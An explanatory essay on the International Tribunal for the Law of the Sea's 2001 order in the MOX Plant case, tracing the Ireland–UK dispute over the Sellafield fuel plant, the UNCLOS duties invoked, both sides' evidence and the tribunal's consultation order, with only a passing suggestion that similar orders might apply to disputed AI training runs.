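# The MOX Plant order of 2001: cooperation instead of suspension, and what it offers for disputed AI training runs

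## The plant, the two governments and the tribunal's power to act before judgment

On 3 December 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, refused Ireland's request to suspend a new British nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast of north-west England. In the same order, *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), its judges unanimously required Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate by exchanging information about the plant, monitoring its risks to the Irish Sea and devising measures to prevent pollution.

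A provisional measure is a binding order that a court makes before it decides a case, to protect rights or prevent serious harm. Ireland wanted one that would stop the plant, but it got a consultation order, which obliges governments to share information and consult while the disputed activity goes ahead. A government that objected to another risky project abroad, such as training a powerful AI model, might one day get the same kind of order.

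### What the plant was for

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium oxide. After three to five years, waste products have built up, the fuel works less well, and a little of the uranium has turned into plutonium. Reprocessing separates the spent fuel into uranium, plutonium and waste. The plutonium's owner can then store it or reuse it, and the Sellafield plant was meant for reuse. Its operator would mix plutonium dioxide and uranium dioxide powders, press and bake them into ceramic pellets, and load the pellets into fuel rods. The product is mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, typically 3 to 10 per cent plutonium. The United Kingdom (2001), in its written response to ITLOS, said this would reduce plutonium stocks and the need for fresh uranium. No British reactor used MOX fuel at the time, so the whole output, up to 120 tonnes of heavy metal a year, was for export, with Japan among the expected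 customers.

The plutonium would come from the neighbouring Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which had been separating plutonium from spent fuel at Sellafield since 1994. Some official documents, including the ITLOS press release, *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 3* (2003), mistakenly describe the MOX plant as a facility for reprocessing spent fuel. As the British government pointed out, the plant manufactured fuel.

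Making MOX fuel is essentially a dry process with very small discharges of its own, so Ireland had little pollution to point to if the factory alone was in dispute. A report for the European Parliament in August 2001 attributed about 90 per cent of the radioactive discharges from Britain's nuclear programme to reprocessing. Ireland argued that the factory would bring the THORP reprocessing plant more work and a longer life, so THORP's discharges were part of the case as well. It amended its claim in January 2002 to say so expressly. Norway's environment minister had made the same point to her British counterpart, writing that the plant would "strengthen the commercial basis for reprocessing activities at Sellafield". Britain answered that THORP was a separate industrial process with its own authorisations.

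British Nuclear Fuels plc (BNFL), a commercial company wholly owned by the British government, operated both plants. According to Ireland's (2001) request to ITLOS, the trade secretary and the Treasury Solicitor held all the shares. So the government that had to decide whether the MOX plant could open also owned the company that would lose money if it stayed shut.

A lot of the money had already gone. BNFL finished building in September 1996 at a cost of about £300 million, and by 2001 the total had reached about £470 million. Ministers left the capital cost out when they judged the plant's economics, which is defensible if the only question is whether to open a plant that already exists. On that basis their consultants put the value of going ahead, compared with cancelling, at £216 million. (The plant later failed commercially.)

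### Why Ireland objected

Sellafield lies 184 kilometres from the nearest point in Ireland, by the European Commission's measurement. About 1.5 million of Ireland's 3.8 million people lived along the coast facing it. The Irish Sea, which lies between, is small and semi-enclosed, covering about 47,000 square kilometres with only two narrow openings to the Atlantic. In the full written case it later gave the arbitrators, Ireland (2002) described a closed summer current west of the Isle of Man that tends to draw radioactive material towards the Irish side and keep it there. It also described patches of mud on the seabed that hold plutonium, and cited an estimate of 200 kilograms of plutonium in the Irish Sea from the OSPAR Commission, which oversees a 1992 treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic.

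None of that plutonium came from the MOX plant, which had not opened. Discharges from Sellafield began in the early 1950s and rose sharply in the 1970s. Irish governments had been raising concerns about the site since the 1950s, and by the 1990s they opposed any expansion. In a joint declaration, seven of the ITLOS judges traced the "almost complete lack of cooperation" over the new plant to this older dispute. They added that the other activities at Sellafield were not before them, so the tribunal could not act on Ireland's deepest grievance.

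Falsified records were another, more recent reason for distrust. At a smaller demonstration plant at Sellafield, workers had been copying figures from earlier batches of MOX pellets instead of measuring samples. *The Independent* exposed this in 1999, according to the trade news site edie's *Government okays Sellafield plant for commercial production of MOX fuel*. British nuclear inspectors found one example from 1996 and concluded that a plant with a proper safety culture would not have had the problem. Japan reportedly suspended its imports. Britain replied that the new plant was a different facility and that its automated process ruled out a repeat.

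### From the 1993 statement to the request of 9 November 2001

In October 1993 BNFL produced an environmental statement for its planning application, which concluded that the plant's radioactive discharges would be insignificant. Ireland objected in 1994 that the statement contained no information on the radiation doses people in Ireland would receive during normal operation and no assessment of accidents. The local council still granted permission in February 1994, and according to Ireland, nobody ever updated the statement.

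At that point neither country was a party to the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the treaty Ireland would later bring its case under. Ireland ratified it in June 1996 and the United Kingdom acceded in July 1997, when the building was already complete. That may be why Ireland's claim focused on the authorisation to operate the plant.

Under European law, that authorisation required "justification", a finding that the benefits of an activity involving radiation outweigh its detriments. The British authorities held five public consultations on the question between 1997 and 2001. Ireland took part in all five and each time asked for the full text of the consultants' reports, but the British side always refused, citing commercial confidentiality. The withheld passages covered matters such as how much plutonium the plant would process, how long it would run and how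 many shipments would cross the sea.

Ireland first raised UNCLOS in a letter of 30 July 1999. It told ITLOS that the United Kingdom never answered the legal points in that letter. It also said that it sent a second, longer letter in December 1999 asking for a new environmental assessment before any authorisation, and that the reply in March 2000 did not mention this request. In June 2001 Ireland began a separate arbitration under the OSPAR Convention to obtain one of the consultants' reports. Most of this account comes from Ireland's own pleading. The United Kingdom complained that Ireland had declined its offer in October 2001 to exchange views.

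On 3 October 2001 the British environment and health secretaries decided that making MOX fuel at Sellafield was justified, which removed the last large obstacle. Two days later, at a meeting in London, Irish officials told their British counterparts that the decision violated UNCLOS. On 16 October Ireland sent a letter demanding that Britain suspend the authorisation immediately. The British environment secretary replied on 18 October that she was anxious to exchange views. Ireland answered on 23 October that there was no point unless Britain was willing to suspend the authorisation, and the next day Britain said it was not.

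Ireland started arbitration the next day, 25 October, and gave the United Kingdom two weeks to suspend the plant voluntarily. Ministers declined, as the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, confirmed in a written parliamentary answer (*HC Deb 19 November 2001 vol 375 c101W*, 2001). On 9 November Ireland took its request to ITLOS.

The matter was urgent because the plant was about to be commissioned, meaning started up by introducing plutonium. BNFL had planned to open the first can of plutonium around 23 November, but postponed this to about 20 December. In a letter to the campaign group Friends of the Earth, which was challenging the decision in the English courts, the company acknowledged that reversing the start-up would become much more costly and complicated once plutonium was inside. The two governments later argued over several points, including whether this made the start-up irreversible.

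### The duties Ireland invoked

Ireland accused the United Kingdom of breaking a long list of UNCLOS articles, but they come down to pollution, assessment and cooperation.

Articles 192 to 194 concern pollution. States must protect and preserve the marine environment, take the measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control pollution, and ensure that activities under their control do not cause pollution damage to other states. Ireland claimed a right on this basis not to have its waters polluted, which is a substantive right because it concerns the harm itself. (It added more specific articles on pollution from land, from ships and through the air.)

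Ireland also claimed procedural rights to information, consultation and a proper environmental assessment. Under Article 206, when a state has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea, it must assess the effects "as far as practicable" and share the results. Both quoted phrases leave the state some discretion. Britain argued that no such grounds existed because the discharges would be so small, and that BNFL had carried out an assessment anyway.

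The treaty's wording on cooperation is weaker than Ireland needed. Under article 123, states around a semi-enclosed sea "should" cooperate and must "endeavour" to coordinate their protection of it. Article 197 uses the firmer word "shall", but the duty is to cooperate in drafting international rules, standards and recommended practices. The United Kingdom read article 197 this way and said it had met the duty by joining the OSPAR Convention.

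Ireland read the two articles, together with general international law, as requiring a state to notify a neighbour about a plant like this one, answer its questions in good time and take its interests into account. Among other authorities, Ireland cited the 1957 Lac Lanoux arbitration between Spain and France over a shared river system. The arbitrators held that the upstream state had to give reasonable consideration to the downstream state's interests but could still prefer its own scheme. The case therefore supported a right for Ireland to be heard, but not a right to veto the plant.

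Ireland feared pollution, and it relied on procedural rights as a protection against it. It later explained to the arbitrators that a failure to assess or consult does no physical damage directly, but "cuts out a safety mechanism" that the treaty contains to stop such damage from happening. Procedural claims also had a tactical advantage, because it is much easier to prove that a government did not answer a letter than that a plant will pollute. Proving pollution takes scientific evidence, which the neighbour may not have, particularly when the other government is withholding the figures. A procedural right can also be lost without any radioactivity reaching Ireland, since an assessment meant to inform a decision is much less useful once the decision has taken effect.

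### Two tribunals and article 290

Article 287 of UNCLOS allows each state to choose in advance between ITLOS, the International Court of Justice and two forms of arbitration. If the parties to a dispute have not accepted the same procedure, the default is arbitration under Annex VII, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* page explains. Ireland and the United Kingdom had not, so the dispute itself had to go to a five-member arbitral tribunal.

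This tribunal did not yet exist. Each government names one arbitrator, and the two governments then try to agree on the other three. If they cannot, the president of ITLOS appoints them. This takes at least about four months, according to *Arbitration in the Law of the Sea* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel. In this case, the latest date for forming the arbitral tribunal was 6 February 2002, about seven weeks after the planned commissioning. ITLOS already had judges in office and could hold a hearing ten days after Ireland filed. Its role was to deal with the period before the arbitral tribunal was formed, and the arbitrators would decide whether the United Kingdom had broken the treaty.

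This power comes from article 290 of the convention that the United Nations (1982) adopted at Montego Bay, Jamaica. Paragraph 1 covers the ordinary case, in which a court is already handling the dispute. If the court considers that it has jurisdiction prima facie, or at first sight, it may order whatever measures it thinks fit to protect the rights that each side claims or to prevent "serious harm" to the sea. The measures last until the final decision. The practice of the International Court of Justice influenced the drafters, but they added protection of the sea, since that court's statute mentions only the preservation of rights.

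Paragraph 5 applies when the arbitral tribunal has not yet been formed. The parties have two weeks to agree on a court to hear the request for interim protection, and if they fail to agree, the request goes to ITLOS. That is why Ireland, which had asked for suspension on 25 October, waited until 9 November to apply there. ITLOS must then find that the future tribunal would have jurisdiction prima facie and that the urgency of the situation requires measures now. The jurisdiction test is easy to meet, since ITLOS asked only whether the articles Ireland cited appeared to offer a basis for jurisdiction.

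The United Kingdom also wanted proof of a real risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage to a right that a later judgment could not repair. Article 290 does not use that phrase, but the idea underlies most interim orders, because there is less reason to act early if the final judgment can repair the damage.

A court may act under article 290 only if a party asks and both sides have had the chance to be heard. ITLOS's rules let it prescribe something different from what the applicant requested, so it did not have to choose between suspending the plant and doing nothing. Its measures are binding because paragraph 6 of the article requires the parties to comply promptly. Until June 2001, the International Court of Justice had not settled whether its own provisional measures were binding. Once formed, the arbitral tribunal may change, cancel or confirm ITLOS's measures.

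That last power explains why urgency was the harder test for Ireland. ITLOS read paragraph 5 to mean that harmful or prejudicial action must be likely to occur before the arbitral tribunal is constituted, because after that the arbitrators can deal with it. Ireland mostly feared decades of discharges, shipments and stored waste, but it had to show that such action was likely by early February.

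## What Ireland asked for and how Britain answered, November 2001

Ireland asked ITLOS for four orders, to apply until the arbitral tribunal was in place. The United Kingdom would have to:

1. suspend the authorisation of 3 October immediately, or take whatever other steps would prevent the plant from operating;
2. stop all movements through its waters of radioactive materials associated with the plant or with preparations for running it;
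3. do nothing that might aggravate the dispute or make it harder to solve;
4. do nothing that might prejudice Ireland's rights under the arbitrators' eventual decision.

Ireland promised to observe the last two itself.

Britain filed its answer on 15 November, asking the judges to reject Ireland's request and make Ireland pay Britain's costs. It argued in part that Ireland had brought the dispute to the wrong forum. Under article 282 of UNCLOS, if two states have already agreed on another binding procedure for a dispute, they must use that one. Britain said that the complaint about withheld information belonged in arbitration under the OSPAR Convention, and that the complaints about the environmental assessment and the economic justification belonged before the European Court of Justice. Ireland replied that one act can break several treaties, and that OSPAR did not contain the detailed duties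 Ireland was relying on.

Twenty-one judges heard the two governments on 19 and 20 November. One was Alberto Székely, a Mexican whom Ireland appointed for the case because the court had no Irish member, as ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Provisional Measures* records. The governments spent much of the hearing arguing over what would happen in the seven weeks between the planned start-up on 20 December and 6 February, and which of them had to prove it.

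### Discharges and doses

Ireland's first premise was that radioactivity was certain to reach the sea as soon as the plant started and could not be removed, however "minimal" Britain thought the discharges. In its 1993 environmental statement, BNFL expected washing floors and fuel assemblies to produce about 107 cubic metres of waste water a year, which would be treated at THORP and then discharged into the Irish Sea. Some contaminated air would also leave through the ventilation. Ireland complained that the statement gave the volume of the water but not the amount or type of radioactivity in it.

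Britain agreed that the water would pick up some radioactivity but called the content "infinitesimally small". It supported this with estimates of the radiation dose people would receive, in microsieverts (millionths of a sievert). On the conversion Britain used, one microsievert carries a one in twenty million chance of causing a fatal cancer. The table compares the plant's estimated doses with other figures from the British pleading.

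| Microsieverts a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 0.000003 | Most exposed group in Britain, from the plant's liquid discharges (people in Ireland would get considerably less) |
| 0.00004 | Most exposed group on the Irish coast, from the plant's discharges to air |
| 0.002 | Most exposed group in Britain, from the plant's discharges to air |
| 1.4 | A heavy eater of fish and shellfish from the north-west Irish Sea, 1997 |
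| 300 | British limit for the public from a single new source |
| 2,200 | Average natural background in the United Kingdom |

The figure for the Irish coast is equivalent to a one in 500 billion chance of fatal cancer per year of exposure. According to ITLOS's *The Mox Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, read out at the hearing the Environment Agency's conclusion that the dose from the plant was less than a millionth of natural background radiation.

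These figures were all British predictions. A government ministry had estimated the doses in Britain, and the figure for the Irish coast came from the United Kingdom's 1996 submission to the European Commission. The Commission based its favourable opinion of February 1997 on that submission, so the opinion was not a separate measurement. But Ireland offered no rival estimate in its request, and in 1997 and 1998 it had accepted that the discharges were "likely to be small". Even if Britain's figure for the Irish coast was a thousand times too low, the true dose would still be a small fraction of what people who ate a lot of local seafood were already getting.

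Nobody had made a separate estimate for the start-up months. Britain treated the dose from normal operation as an upper limit, which seems fair because BNFL would increase the amount of material gradually. Seven weeks at full output would produce about a seventh of the annual dose. So the figures are good evidence that routine discharges before February would not harm anyone's health in Ireland, but they don't measure the risk of accidents.

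Ireland also had a legal argument that did not depend on the size of the dose. In the 1998 Sintra declaration, ministers from the OSPAR countries agreed to reduce radioactive discharges so that by 2020 the additional concentrations in the sea would be "close to zero". Ireland read this, together with the precautionary principle, as a presumption against discharges from any new source. On that reading, even a harmless discharge could violate Ireland's rights. But under the declaration, governments were also supposed to take account of technical feasibility and the effects on people and wildlife, and a discharge this small is arguably close to zero already.

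The indirect discharges were a bigger worry. At the hearing, Ireland's Attorney General, Michael McDowell, complained that Britain had never assessed the extra discharges from THORP as part of the MOX decision. ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings* (2001) contain his full speech. His complaint was reasonable for the project as a whole, but it was a much weaker argument for urgency, since THORP would spend the next few months reprocessing fuel under contracts signed years before, whether or not the MOX plant opened.

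### The radioactivity already in the sea

Most of Ireland's scientific evidence was about past contamination. It relied on the August 2001 report for the European Parliament, by the consultancy WISE-Paris, which estimated that the mud of the Irish Sea held between 250 and 500 kilograms of plutonium from Sellafield. Over the decades, by the same report's estimate, the site had also discharged more than 40,000 trillion becquerels of caesium-137. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

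The judges sent the parties written questions after the hearing. In reply, Ireland (2001) cited data from the mid-1990s to show that Irish Sea water contained more caesium-137 than water in the Atlantic, Pacific, Indian and Arctic oceans, the English Channel, the Mediterranean or the Baltic.

The United Kingdom answered that discharges of the main radioactive substances had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their 1970s peaks. This is consistent with Ireland's evidence, which described what had already accumulated in the sea. Some of the substances last so long that the contamination remains even when discharges fall.

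Britain also quoted Ireland's Radiological Protection Institute, two of whose staff were in the Irish delegation at the hearing. The institute named the Sellafield reprocessing plant as the main source of radioactive contamination in the Irish marine environment. It called the resulting doses "clearly objectionable" but said they did not pose a significant health risk to people in Ireland. The dose to the heavy seafood eater in the table was about 35,000 times the airborne dose predicted from the MOX plant on the Irish coast.

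The two governments also disagreed about the quality of the WISE-Paris report. Britain, citing an Irish newspaper, dismissed it as a leaked document that scientists had called "unscientific". A few days after the hearing, Ireland told the court that the Parliament had now published the report, and that the panel responsible had decided to do so without dissent. This partly answered the complaint about leaking, but not the one about the science. The dispute hardly mattered to the question before the judges, because the report was about reprocessing. Existing contamination is a good reason to be careful about adding more, but it is not evidence of what the new plant would add by February.

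### Accidents and terrorist attacks

Ireland next argued that opening the plutonium can would create a new source from which radioactivity could escape by accident. It said that breathing in less than 100 micrograms of plutonium dioxide, an amount too small to see, would very probably cause lung cancer. It also quoted the British inspectors' criticism of the safety culture at the demonstration plant where workers had falsified records. Britain replied that the falsified measurements concerned fuel quality and had no safety implications.

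At the hearing, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ireland argued that the plant and its shipments would be new targets. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency had said that countries must demonstrate to their neighbours "that strong security systems are in place". Ireland said that Britain had not done so, and that the two governments needed a response plan before the plant opened.

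Britain's nuclear security regulator had advised that making and transporting MOX fuel posed negligible security risks, and it confirmed this advice after the September 11 attacks. Britain said the plant was one of many on a large industrial site and would not make Sellafield a more likely target. It would not disclose the security measures, so Ireland could not check these assurances for itself.

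The site held greater dangers than the new plant. According to the WISE-Paris report, 21 tanks at Sellafield contained at least 1,575 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid waste, and a release from them could be far worse than the Chernobyl accident. But the tanks would be there with or without the MOX plant. The judges needed an estimate of the extra risk from starting up the plant, and neither government's written case contained one. In 1997 the European Commission had found that an accident would not cause significant radiation doses in other countries, but its finding covered only accidents of the type and size that Britain had described in its submission.

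Ireland's case on transport was weaker, because Britain said that no ship would carry material to or from the plant before the summer of 2002. Ireland's best counterexample was the fuel with the falsified records, which was coming back from Japan and contained 255 kilograms of plutonium that Ireland expected to go to the new plant. But that shipment would arrive in April 2002 at the earliest, two months after the latest date for forming the arbitral tribunal.

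### Could Britain undo the start-up?

BNFL had already tested the plant with uranium. It was now moving sealed plutonium containers into the building to calibrate the radiation monitors and test the shielding. On 20 December, it planned to open a can and feed plutonium into the machinery.

In October an Irish minister had called this step "irreversible". By November Ireland was calling it "near-irreversible", because removing the contamination would be difficult and expensive. The plant would stay contaminated even if BNFL stopped feeding in plutonium.

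The United Kingdom said that BNFL could stop at any time, treat and store the contaminated material, and if necessary decommission the plant. This would be expensive, but BNFL would bear the cost. Britain argued that a court cannot grant a state interim protection on the ground that someone else might lose money if that state wins.

This argument is convincing about physical damage, but it overlooks how the expense of shutting down a contaminated plant might affect later decisions. Ministers had already disregarded the construction costs because that money was spent. Once the plant was contaminated, stopping would also be expensive, which would be another reason to carry on. Ireland came close to making this point when it said that a ruling in its favour would be futile if the plant was already running.

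Britain also argued that waiting would be expensive. Keeping the plant and its staff ready would cost about £385,000 a week, or roughly £2.7 million for the seven weeks. BNFL would lose more if customers left. Its first customer had reserved capacity with a competitor in case BNFL was late, and losing that contract would cost over £10 million. Losing the second customer as well would cost at least another £10 million, with further orders worth tens of millions in doubt.

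McDowell replied that the plant had already stood idle for more than five years and that Britain would lose nothing by waiting. He exaggerated, but delays before Ireland's request had already done much of the damage. BNFL had missed three of its four delivery dates for the second customer. Britain pointed out that Ireland had not offered to pay for the delay if it lost the case.

### An assessment from 1993

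Ireland argued that the 1993 environmental statement was inadequate when BNFL wrote it and was now out of date. The statement had not considered the shipments or any alternatives to the plant. Since 1993, UNCLOS and the OSPAR Convention had come into force for both countries, and ministers had adopted the Sintra declaration. Ireland cited the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo dam project on the Danube, which held that states must take new environmental standards into account even when continuing activities they began earlier.

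Britain said that BNFL had followed the European directive on environmental assessment and that Ireland had never shown the 1993 environmental statement to be wrong. The British authorities had also done more work since then. The 1996 submission to the Commission included the dose on the Irish coast, which Ireland had found missing from the 1993 statement. The Environment Agency examined discharges, accidents and transport in its proposed decision of 1998. The authorities therefore knew more by 2001 than the 1993 statement suggests, but nobody had brought this work together in the new assessment under UNCLOS that Ireland had asked for.

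This complaint was important because it let Ireland point to a loss that would occur on 20 December itself. Ireland argued that if Britain had a duty to assess the plant and consult Ireland before starting it, Britain could not perform that duty afterwards.

The United Kingdom replied that a procedural breach could not justify stopping the plant without evidence of irreparable harm. It relied on a 1976 case in which Greece said that Turkish exploration of the Aegean seabed violated Greece's exclusive right to information about the seabed's resources. The International Court of Justice refused interim measures because the breach might be "capable of reparation". The comparison is not exact, because it is harder to see how compensation could make up for a lost chance to influence a decision than for lost commercial information.

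### Burden of proof and precaution

Normally the state that asks for an order has to show that the order is needed. McDowell argued that the precautionary principle requires decision-makers to be prudent when there is uncertainty, and that here it instead placed the burden on Britain to show that the plant would do no harm. Ireland also wanted the judges to apply the principle when deciding whether the situation was urgent.

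The 1992 Rio Declaration, which contains the best-known wording of the precautionary principle, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Ireland was asking for more. The Rio wording allows states to act on incomplete evidence, but it assumes that a serious threat exists and does not require the other side to prove an activity harmless.

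Britain based its reply on that last point. It took no position on whether the precautionary principle was binding law (McDowell treated this as a concession). It said that precaution applies only where there are reasonable grounds for concern, and that Ireland had not shown any, given the doses and the Commission's opinion. It accepted that Ireland did not have to prove that harm was probable, but said the risk had to be real and more than a remote possibility.

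Both governments cited the Southern Bluefin Tuna case of 1999, in which ITLOS had told Australia, New Zealand and Japan to act with "prudence and caution" to protect the fish. Ireland argued that radioactive waste called for at least as much caution. Britain pointed out that the three countries had all agreed the tuna stock was at its lowest level ever. It also cited the Nuclear Tests cases of the 1970s, in which Australia and New Zealand won interim orders against France after showing that earlier tests had dropped measurable fallout in the region.

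Britain had the stronger argument on discharges, because it had given specific estimates and Ireland had not said what was wrong with them. Its position on security was weaker, since it was criticising Ireland for a lack of evidence while keeping the relevant information secret.

### The information Ireland could not get

Ireland wanted to see the full text of two consultants' reports, one by PA Consulting, published in December 1997, and one by Arthur D. Little, published in July 2001. The British authorities had removed most of the financial and quantitative information from both. Besides citing commercial confidentiality, Britain argued in September 2001 that publication would damage the economic case for the plant. This argument is unlikely to have reassured Ireland, which doubted that the plant had an economic case.

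Ireland described its correspondence with Britain as slow and frustrating. It asked for the full PA report in July 1999, sent a reminder in November and got a refusal in December. In May 2001 the British environment minister wrote that he was "still considering" another request. By Ireland's account, Britain gave no substantive answer until Ireland had started the separate OSPAR arbitration. Ireland then asked Britain to hold off authorising the plant until that case was over, and Britain declined.

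Ireland asked Britain on 30 October 2001 when the plant would begin operating, sent a reminder a week later, and still had no answer when it went to ITLOS. It knew the starting date, 20 December, only because BNFL's lawyers had given it in the English court case. Ireland also said that Britain had told it nothing about plans for emergencies at the plant.

The United Kingdom argued that Ireland had no right to the commercial information and that the OSPAR arbitrators should decide the matter. It said the British authorities had considered Ireland's views in all five public consultations, and that disagreeing with Ireland was not the same as refusing to cooperate. Some of the information was already public. The 1993 statement, for example, had forecast about 15 movements of fuel containers a year to the Far East.

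The missing figures would probably not have changed the assessment for the next seven weeks. They mattered more in the long run, because Ireland could not work out the plant's total effect without knowing how much plutonium it would process and for how many years.

Britain was more open to talks than to a suspension. In the same written answer, it said that the two governments could usefully discuss the frequency of shipments in confidence. If Ireland had agreed to exchange views, Britain would have listened to its security concerns to see whether it could meet them, and would have considered suggestions for further protecting the sea. Ireland objected to the timing. It told the judges that if Britain authorised the plant first and consulted afterwards, Britain's neighbours would face a fait accompli.

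## The order of 3 December 2001, step by step

ITLOS issued its order thirteen days after the hearing ended. Most of the order's 89 numbered paragraphs recount the procedure and the two governments' arguments. The judges' own reasoning takes up fewer than thirty paragraphs, most of them a single sentence long.

### Jurisdiction (paragraphs 48 to 62)

The judges first rejected Britain's argument that the dispute belonged in OSPAR arbitration or before the European Court of Justice. They said those procedures are for disputes about the OSPAR and European treaties, and Ireland's dispute was about UNCLOS. Rights in two treaties can be identical and still exist separately, and courts may read the same words differently because the treaties have different contexts and purposes.

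Britain had also complained that Ireland refused to exchange views before suing. ITLOS replied that a state need not continue exchanging views once it concludes that agreement is no longer possible.

These findings were provisional. Thomas Mensah, one of the 21 judges, published an article on such cases the following year. Mensah (2002), in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, recalled that ITLOS had also found prima facie jurisdiction in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case, where the arbitrators later decided that they had none. (Britain's European objection would come back too.)

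### The definition of urgency (paragraphs 63 to 66)

Ireland lost on the test in paragraph 64, which counted only harm or prejudice likely before the arbitral tribunal was formed, by about 6 February 2002. Mensah accepted that this test could mean refusing a measure despite evidence of harm later in the case.

Mensah also thought ITLOS would refuse provisional measures if the harm was reversible. Britain had argued that irreparable prejudice was required, but the judges did not include this requirement in paragraph 64.

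In paragraphs 67 to 77, the judges set out the two governments' arguments without saying which they accepted. They made no finding on the size of the discharges, the risk of a terrorist attack, whether BNFL could undo the start-up, or who had to prove what. The order therefore cannot be cited as a finding that the plant was safe.

### Britain's assurances (paragraphs 78 to 80)

On the last afternoon of the hearing, one of Ireland's lawyers, Vaughan Lowe, asked whether Britain was promising that there would be no shipments until the summer of 2002, and what it meant by "summer". According to the ITLOS transcript, he reminded the judges of the Great Belt case, in which Denmark had volunteered an undertaking and the International Court of Justice had then seen no need for interim measures. Ireland wanted a similar undertaking from Britain.

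Richard Plender replied for Britain. According to the hearing minutes published by ITLOS (2001), he said that commissioning the plant would cause no additional sea transports before the summer of 2002. The plant would export no MOX fuel until then, and THORP would import no spent fuel under contracts for turning it into MOX fuel. He added that the judges could take "summer" to mean "October". The judges quoted these statements in the order and placed them on record as assurances.

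The assurances were narrower than they sound. Plender explained that British counsel had worded them to exclude ordinary shipments to and from THORP. The fuel with the falsified records would still return from Japan, probably in late 2002, and go into a storage pool. Plender also described his dates as "anticipation", in some cases "rather confident anticipation", of arrangements that nobody had yet made.

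When the judges quoted Plender's sentence about additional transports in paragraph 78, they also left out its opening words, "Before summer 2002", so the assurance reads as if it had no end date. The ITLOS press release of the same day included that limit. Britain must have meant the limited version, because the plant's whole purpose was to export fuel.

Even so, the assurances ran until October, nearly eight months after the latest date for forming the arbitral tribunal, so there was little reason to order a halt to shipments. The assurances probably required no change from Britain, since BNFL had no such shipments planned. Britain gave no assurance about the plant itself, and BNFL remained free to open the first can of plutonium on 20 December.

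### The refusal (paragraph 81)

ITLOS refused Ireland's requests in one sentence. It said that, in the circumstances of the case, it "does not find that the urgency of the situation requires" the measures Ireland wanted in the short period before the arbitral tribunal was formed. The judges did not say which circumstances they meant. Mensah later listed the conflicting evidence about risk, the assurances on transport, the technical possibility of decommissioning the plant after it had started operating and, "above all", the short period.

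This leaves Ireland's best argument on timing unanswered. Ireland had said an environmental assessment and consultation before start-up would become impossible on 20 December, well within the period that counted. The judges may have thought this loss was reparable, or that consultation could still be useful after start-up, but they did not say so.

The refusal appears only in the reasoning. In the operative part, which is what the judges voted on, they unanimously ordered consultation, required reports and left each government to pay its own costs. Székely, the judge Ireland had appointed, could therefore vote for the order even though he wanted to stop the plant, as he explained in an opinion that ITLOS published with it.

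Ireland had also asked the judges to order Britain not to aggravate the dispute. In paragraph 85 the judges wrote that both governments "should" avoid aggravating or extending it, but they did not repeat this in the operative part.

### A measure nobody had requested (paragraphs 82 to 84)

In the next paragraph, which begins "Considering, however", ITLOS called the duty to cooperate "a fundamental principle in the prevention of pollution of the marine environment". It found this duty in Part XII of UNCLOS, which deals with protecting the sea, and in general international law. If Britain has a duty to cooperate, Ireland has a corresponding right, which ITLOS can preserve by a provisional measure. The judges therefore did not have to find that serious harm to the sea was likely, and they avoided relying on the weak wording of article 123.

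In paragraph 84 the judges added that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and devise ways to deal with them. ITLOS had used the same phrase in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case, where it limited the three countries' annual catches, but here it required only talks. The judges did not mention the precautionary principle in their own reasoning, so they neither accepted nor rejected Ireland's claim that Britain had to prove the plant harmless.

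Neither government had asked for a consultation order. ITLOS relied on article 89(5) of its Rules, which lets it prescribe measures "different in whole or in part from those requested". Mensah read UNCLOS to mean that once a party requests measures, the judges can choose any they consider appropriate. Ivan Shearer, an ad hoc judge in the tuna case, suggested that article 89(5) might go beyond the powers UNCLOS gives ITLOS.

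Practice has gone against Shearer. In *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, Peter Tomka, then vice-president of the International Court of Justice, and the law lecturer Gleider Hernández counted three early cases in which ITLOS adopted measures that no party had requested: the tuna case, the MOX case and a 2003 dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over land reclamation. The power is useful because it lets judges order something between stopping an activity and ignoring the complaint. But the parties may never have argued about what such a measure should contain, which may be one reason the MOX measure was so general.

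ITLOS never explained why consultation was urgent. Under paragraph 5 of article 290, it can act only if the situation is urgent, and it had just found no urgency that required Ireland's measures. The most likely explanation is that urgency depends on the measure. Talks about a plant due to start in 17 days could not usefully wait until February, but Ireland had not shown that an order to stop the plant was needed before then. The judges' insistence that the talks start "forthwith" fits this reading.

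### What the two governments had to do

The measure required Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate and, for this purpose, to enter into consultations immediately in order to:

- exchange further information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea of commissioning the plant;
- monitor the risks or effects of its operation for the Irish Sea;
- devise, "as appropriate", measures to prevent marine pollution that might result from its operation.

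The duty to exchange information covered only consequences for the Irish Sea. Estimates of discharges and studies of accidents clearly fell within it. The figures missing from the consultants' reports were less clearly covered, because Ireland wanted them in order to judge the effect on the sea, while Britain regarded them as commercial. ITLOS did not mention THORP, so to get information about it, Ireland would have to argue that extra reprocessing was a consequence of commissioning the MOX plant.

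The duties to monitor and to prevent pollution both assumed that the plant would run. The governments could discuss how to operate it more safely, but the measure did not require Britain to reconsider whether to operate it.

The order bound both states equally. Ireland as well as Britain had to consult, monitor and report. ITLOS could have directed the measure at Britain alone, since its Rules allow it to indicate which parties must comply. Ireland could no longer insist, as it had in October, that it would exchange views only if Britain was willing to suspend the authorisation. Britain had to consult Ireland despite the five public consultations already held. In practice Britain had more to do, because it had most of the information and controlled the plant.

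On 19 December, the day before the planned start-up, the Foreign Office minister Peter Hain told Parliament in a written answer that the measure was "legally binding" and that the United Kingdom would comply fully (Hansard, 2001).

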